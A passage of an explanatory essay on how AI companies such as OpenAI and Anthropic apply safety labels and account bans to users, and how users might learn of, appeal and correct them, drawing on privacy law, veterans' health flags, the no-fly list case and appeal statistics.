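Other laws require companies to watch for the same signs. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

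Both laws were written for companion apps, which imitate a friend or partner. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant with memory might qualify, though its maker would probably dispute that.

These duties conflict less with the right to deletion than they seem to. An operator can meet them by responding to what Ruth types on 3 March, without storing a label about her for later conversations. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but the report can't include personal information about users, so a count without her name is enough.

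Lawsuits give companies a stronger reason to keep records, but also a reason not to create them. The Raine family's complaint uses the 377 flags on Adam's messages as evidence that OpenAI knew he was in danger. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to create labels only if it is prepared to act on them, or to keep everything so that it can prove it acted. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, American law generally requires it to preserve relevant evidence. In a 2025 copyright case, a federal court went further and ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users unconnected to the dispute. The order lasted for several months.

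The GDPR offers a sensible solution because it ties each use of data to a purpose. A company that needs Ruth's label for a possible legal claim can refuse to erase it, but that need doesn't entitle the company to keep showing the label to the model. It could move the label to an archive that only its lawyers can open, and delete it when the deadline for bringing a claim passes. The archive could still leak, or a court could order its release, as happened with Van Rootselaar's chats. But the model wouldn't see the label, so in September Ruth would get an ordinary answer about her back.

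## How can a user find out about a label and contest it?

Ruth can't ask a company to correct a label she doesn't know about. Whether she finds out depends mostly on what the company does with the label. OpenAI generally emails people when it closes their accounts, but it hasn't announced that it notifies people when a safety summary makes the answers they get more guarded.

### What OpenAI tells a flagged user

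Suppose a programmer gets an email warning her about "cyber abuse". OpenAI tells people in her position to check the email for a reason and appeal through the link in it, or through an online form if they can't open the email. Her appeal should describe her activity and explain why the warning was a mistake.

OpenAI promises little to users it acts against. In *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), it says it "may notify you with details and reasons" and "may reassess" the decision if the user appeals. It does commit to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. It doesn't state how certain it must be before it closes an account. For users in Britain, OpenAI aims to complete reviews within 10 business days, but it will follow up only if it needs more information or has some to share.

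Smaller restrictions can be harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Model Feature Access Issues*, a notice of temporarily limited access can mean that the user has reached a usage limit, changed their subscription, triggered a security alert or come under suspicion of breaking the rules. Only the last of these is a risk label.

A warning may make a clear accusation but omit the details a user needs to contest it. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complained that a warning didn't identify the prompt that triggered it, the rule it broke or what to avoid in future. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, another user said that ordinary web design had led to a warning. A support reply suggested that the work might have resembled misuse, but said that only a manual review could confirm the cause. That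 user would have to defend several hundred requests without knowing which one triggered the warning.

When OpenAI's biology and cyber checks repeatedly block harmless work, the company asks users to send the request ID, a code for a single request, if they have one. Its warnings could probably be more specific and include that code, or at least a date.

### The complaints of mid-2026

OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts in early June 2026 and then restored access, according to a 5 June status notice reproduced in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). The incident lasted less than three hours, and the notice didn't give the number of people affected.

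Later that month, the first poster in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reported losing an account despite belonging to Trusted Access for Cyber. If the post is accurate, OpenAI had approved this person for sensitive security work and then deactivated the account they used for it. Another user in the thread said OpenAI rejected an appeal against a "Cyber Abuse" decision within 10 minutes. A staff member replied that the company was investigating, and one user later quoted an email in which OpenAI apologised for deactivating their account by mistake.

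In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a cybersecurity recruiter describes pasting in the CVs of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. A classifier could easily mistake a list of such skills for an attempt to use them. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal and said it would consider no others.

Forum posts show that people make these complaints, but not how common mistakes are, because people with working accounts have no reason to post and some of those who complain may have broken the rules. OpenAI's own admissions are stronger evidence of mistakes. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about a recent bug and unexplained rejections, and a support reply confirmed that a known issue had led to some incorrect deactivations.

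A quick rejection doesn't prove that no person looked at the appeal, since a reviewer can read one flagrant message in ten minutes. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, states that human agents review appeals against account closures. The company publishes the report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which doesn't allow online platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone.

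seeyoshirun reports in *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug* that OpenAI deactivated an account used to write erotic fiction about adults after flagging it for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI rejected the appeal after 16 minutes, which is too little time to read the account's full history. Perhaps the reviewer read only the flagged passage, or checked that a flag existed without asking whether it was right. Checking only that a flag exists would uphold every deactivation caused by a faulty flagging system.

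Staff reviewed this case after the user posted about it on the forum. The forum therefore works as an informal second appeal, but only for people willing to tell strangers what OpenAI accused them of. Someone whose label concerned a suicidal crisis would have good reason not to post.

### How often appeals succeed

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for account appeals. The company publishes data on EU complaints in separate spreadsheets, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Anthropic reports totals for all its banned accounts, and its *Platform Security* (2025) allows a comparison with an earlier period. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the results that very large online platforms reported to the EU.

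| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Appeals or complaints | Overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |
| Very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 17.7 million | 39% |
| Independent dispute bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 6,641 | 85% |

Anthropic banned about ten times as many accounts in the later period. Users appealed between 3% and 4% of bans in both periods, but their success rate more than doubled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at recognising them, and the totals fit either explanation.

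The platforms' 39% can't be applied to AI assistants, because most of these complaints concern posts, videos and products for sale. Even among the platforms, the rate ranged from 10% at YouTube to 94% at the shopping site SHEIN. Outside reviewers ruled against platforms much more often, but they received only about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. People who persist that far probably have unusually strong cases.

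Independent reviewers also need to see what the user wrote. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes with social media platforms, overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). But in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms can't or won't supply the content needed for an independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Some of the reversals may therefore reflect missing evidence more than a finding that the platform was wrong.

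### Would a data request show Ruth the label?

If Ruth suspected that a label was affecting the answers she got, she might first turn off ChatGPT's memory. This wouldn't help, because safety features can still use "limited, safety-relevant context" in rare, high-risk situations, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The same applies to a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in her history (OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*).

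She could also ask ChatGPT whether it has a note about her. But models often give wrong answers about their own instructions, and a router or filter might have used a note that the model never saw. Comparing the answers she gets when signed in and signed out would be a little better, but answers vary between attempts, and the signed-out session might use a different model.

Downloading her data may not settle the question either. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes a file of conversations and "other data", which might or might not include safety summaries. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT* lists the files people found in their exports in February 2026, and none is for safety labels. But OpenAI announced the summaries three months later, so the list can't show whether exports now include them.

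A formal access request under the GDPR is more promising, because it covers all personal data, not just what the company puts in a standard download. Ruth could ask specifically for safety summaries, classifier scores, flags and reviewers' notes. Claude users could ask for the classification scores that Anthropic keeps for up to seven years after flagging a chat. The law may entitle people to these records, but it is unclear whether either company includes them in its replies.

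People who lose their accounts may also lose the evidence they need to contest the decision. *Seeking Advice After ChatGPT Account Deactivation and Pending Privacy Request* is by a user who had turned to ChatGPT during mental health struggles and lost years of journals and other writing. OpenAI had rejected the appeal, and the user was still waiting for a reply to a separate request for the data. Anthropic handles this better by letting banned users of its consumer plans log in to export their data.

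### What a real contest needs

The first requirement is that the company tell the user what it recorded and when, how the record affects answers, and when that effect will end. For Ruth, this notice would be enough: "On 3 March you said you wanted to die. Until mid-May, ChatGPT will take this into account when you ask about medicines." A general sentence in a privacy policy would not be enough, because it wouldn't tell her that she had a label.

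Ruth also needs to see the evidence for the label, including the original messages as well as the company's summary of them. In child welfare, showing a parent the evidence might identify the person who reported them. Sharing the evidence is easier here because Ruth wrote the messages herself. If the company has deleted the messages, it should delete the label too.

When the standard of proof is stated, both sides know what they are arguing about. The standard should depend on what the label does. A 5% chance that Ruth is in danger can justify asking how she is, but to close an account, the company should have to show that a violation is at least more likely than not, the standard New York now uses for its child welfare register. OpenAI instead asks users who appeal to explain why the decision was wrong.

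Someone who didn't set the label should review the appeal, and should read the conversation before seeing what the first reviewer decided. Otherwise the earlier decision may influence how they read an ambiguous message. Running the same classifier again would mostly repeat its mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may not fully capture intent, which is usually what these appeals are about.

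Reviews also need a deadline shorter than the label's duration. A 10-business-day review of a seven-day API restriction would finish after the restriction had ended. A late review leaves the label in place just as a rejected appeal would, so if the company misses its deadline, the label should stop affecting answers unless a senior reviewer gives a written reason to extend it.

Finally, the company has to correct every copy of the label. The user who received an apology in June got the account back but found that the paid subscription had become a free one. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. If the company reverses a suspension but leaves the mistaken violation in that history, the next penalty could be harsher.

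Users may have to do the work of correcting an error even when OpenAI admits it. A technical issue in OpenAI's verification process led it to remove some people's access to Daybreak Blue, one level of its cyber programme. OpenAI apologised, but those people had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

### A veteran's right to disagree

American veterans have more of these protections. Under the Veterans Health Administration's *Notice of Privacy Practices* (2019), they can get a copy of their health records and ask for a change to anything "incomplete, inaccurate, untimely, or unrelated to your care". They must ask for the change in writing, give a reason, and send the request to the privacy officer at the hospital or clinic that keeps the record.

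If VHA refuses, it must say so in writing and explain how to appeal. The veteran can also add a statement of disagreement to the record, or ask VHA to include the original request whenever it discloses the disputed information. These rights cover health records in general. *Managing Risk and Care* reports that a VHA directive also lets veterans request that a flag be changed or removed. Staff may set a flag only if they need the information at the start of an encounter and the risk outweighs the loss of privacy. A veteran can therefore argue that a flag fails one of these tests, even if the incident behind it happened.

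Someone like Ruth could also use the word "untimely" to argue that an accurate note about March is out of date or has nothing to do with her back.

Veterans can use these rights only if they know about the flag. Staff in Marion, for example, didn't tell the patient when they changed it. It is also hard to know how often requests succeed because there is no central data on removals.

A statement of disagreement can be a weak remedy in a hospital, where a busy nurse may read the warning and skip the reply. It could work better with an AI model, because the company can make sure the model receives both. For example, a record could read, "The classifier flagged this message for suicide risk. Ruth says she was quoting a song." This is much fairer to Ruth than the first sentence alone, and the company can store her statement without having anyone review it. The model would have to treat her statement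 as unconfirmed, since someone in danger could write the same thing.

### Latif v. Holder and the no-fly list

The US government has defended much stricter secrecy about its no-fly list, which bars people from boarding flights to, from or within the United States if officials suspect they are a terrorist threat. For years, people who complained after an airline turned them away got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it.

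Ayman Latif, a disabled Marine veteran, tried to fly home from Egypt with his family in April 2010 and couldn't board. Because he couldn't return for a medical evaluation, the government cut his disability benefits from $899 a month to $293. He got home that August under a one-time waiver. He and twelve others sued over the lack of a fair way to challenge their listing.

The US government argued that telling people whether and why they were on the No Fly List could expose investigations and help terrorists avoid them. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown of the federal court in Oregon accepted that the security interest was compelling but ruled that the complaints procedure was unconstitutional. Officials needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone. A person who didn't know the reasons couldn't correct a mistake or explain an innocent fact, so any later review would rely on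 a one-sided record.

Brown suggested that the government could provide an unclassified summary of its reasons or show classified evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance, but she didn't order it to reveal everything. That October, the government told seven of the thirteen plaintiffs that they were not on the list. A procedure introduced in 2015 lets Americans who can't board a flight file a complaint, learn whether they are listed, and ask for a summary of the reasons. The government can still withhold evidence under this procedure, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2019.

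AI companies have a weaker case for secrecy than the government had, because their evidence is usually the user's own messages and there is no informant to protect. They may need to hide how a classifier works, but they can still tell someone that they have been labeled for threats of violence. The ruling itself wouldn't help Ruth, because the constitutional right to fair procedure applies to governments, not private companies.

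### Notice to people who mean harm

If the man who told an assistant that he would like to kill his former boss were notified of his label, he might open another account or switch to another company's assistant. Hackers could use notices to learn which requests trigger the classifier. Even a critic of OpenAI's enforcement accepts, in *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, that explaining every signal would help abusers adapt.

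A notice that names only the category of the label gives away much less. "We have a safety record about threats of violence in your chats this week" mostly repeats what a man who made threats already knows. It also reveals that the company noticed, which he might not have guessed from a slightly guarded answer. But he can often learn that from a refusal, while a person with an innocent explanation needs some notice to be able to give it.

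Deciding whether to identify the exact message is harder. The programmer needs it to defend herself, but a hacker could send many variations and learn exactly where the threshold is. A company could tell everyone the category and date, then show the exact message only to someone who appeals and verifies their identity. This would make testing the classifier slower and riskier, but innocent people would have to provide identity documents to see the message.

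In the most serious cases, the company can delay the notice. Under American wiretap law, the government generally has to tell people within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but a judge can postpone this for good reason. The Veterans Health Administration tells patients in writing if it has disclosed their health information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. An AI company could keep a violence label secret while the police decide whether to act, provided that a second person approved the delay and the delay had a fixed end date. Without an end date, the company could easily end up never telling the user.

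### Notice to someone in crisis

On 3 March, an official message about a record might frighten Ruth or make her stop talking. Labelling theory gives some reason to worry about this, as do Tang and colleagues' interviews, in which some users felt that the assistant was watching them. But those users were reacting to unexplained caution, which is what Ruth would experience if the company told her nothing.

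The company could explain the feature at sign-up, before anyone is in crisis. On 3 March the assistant should concentrate on helping her, and the notice about her label could wait a few days. It could present the note as something she can use: "I've kept a short note so that you don't have to explain this again. You can read it or add to it." A later message should then tell her how long the note will affect the answers she gets.

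Delaying the notice does Ruth little harm at first, because some extra care is reasonable on 4 March whether or not she knows the reason. The delay becomes harder to defend after several weeks. There seems to be no good evidence on how people react to such notices from an assistant, so a company should test different wordings with people who have been through a crisis. It should also avoid sending the notice to a phone or email account that an abusive partner might read.

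### Appeals from a billion users

If users could appeal every label, a large company could have many cases to review. The imaginary classifier would flag about 5.6 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users a week. If 3.5% of them appealed, as with Anthropic's bans, reviewers would receive 196,000 cases a week. At ten minutes per case, this would take about 930 people working 35 hours a week. OpenAI could afford that, but the reviewers would read many private conversations.

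Automatic expiry would reduce the number of appeals. If people noticed their labels at a steady rate over a year and strong caution ended after ten weeks, only about a fifth of them would still have reason to appeal against it. The company could also let people delete a label once only light caution remains. It could then reserve human review for closed accounts, police referrals and disputes over strong caution that is still in force.

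Some people will repeatedly file hopeless appeals. Maynard counted about 1.65 million suspensions on very large platforms for clearly unfounded complaints, most of them on YouTube. OpenAI warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. A company could instead allow one full appeal and reopen the case only if the user has new evidence. That would limit the work of handling appeals without making innocent people afraid to file one, provided the company reviewed the first appeal properly.

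Appeals also can't find mistakes that nobody reports. This is the main problem with quiet labels such as safety summaries, because hardly anyone will contest them even if many are wrong. A random audit doesn't depend on users noticing mistakes. If Anthropic had reviewers recheck 1,000 randomly chosen unappealed bans, and about 10% were wrong, the estimate would usually be accurate to within two percentage points. One person could do this in about five weeks at ten minutes per ban. The audit would replace the present range of 42,000 to 1.2 million wrongful bans with a useful estimate.

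The same auditors could check a sample of rejected appeals without knowing the first result. If they would have overturned many of the rejections, the company would know that its appeals process was failing, even if the rejected users had given up. Publishing these figures would let outsiders check whether the process improved.

### Ruth in March and September

On 3 March, the assistant responds to what Ruth says, and the company stores a dated note. If she asks about painkillers the next day, she shouldn't be able to delete the note first, because the note is most likely to protect her then. She could still add an explanation for the assistant to take into account.

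A few days later, the user gets a notice that describes the note and says when the strong caution will end. If she was quoting a song, she can ask for a review. Someone who hasn't seen the case reads the conversation and corrects the label, along with any sentence about suicidal thoughts in the assistant's ordinary memory of her. The company keeps a short record of the mistake.

If she really was suicidal, the label was right and that appeal should fail. The assistant's strong caution would still end in mid-May without any action from her. In September she could open her settings, see that the note now only prompts the assistant to ask how she has been, and delete it as out of date. Someone planning an overdose could also delete it, and the assistant would then not be prompted to ask, but for most people the risk is much lower by September.

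OpenAI hasn't announced a way for Ruth to find out about a label and contest it. If she got a vague answer about her back, she could send an access request for her data, but the reply would probably come too late to help, long after she had read the dose on the packet.
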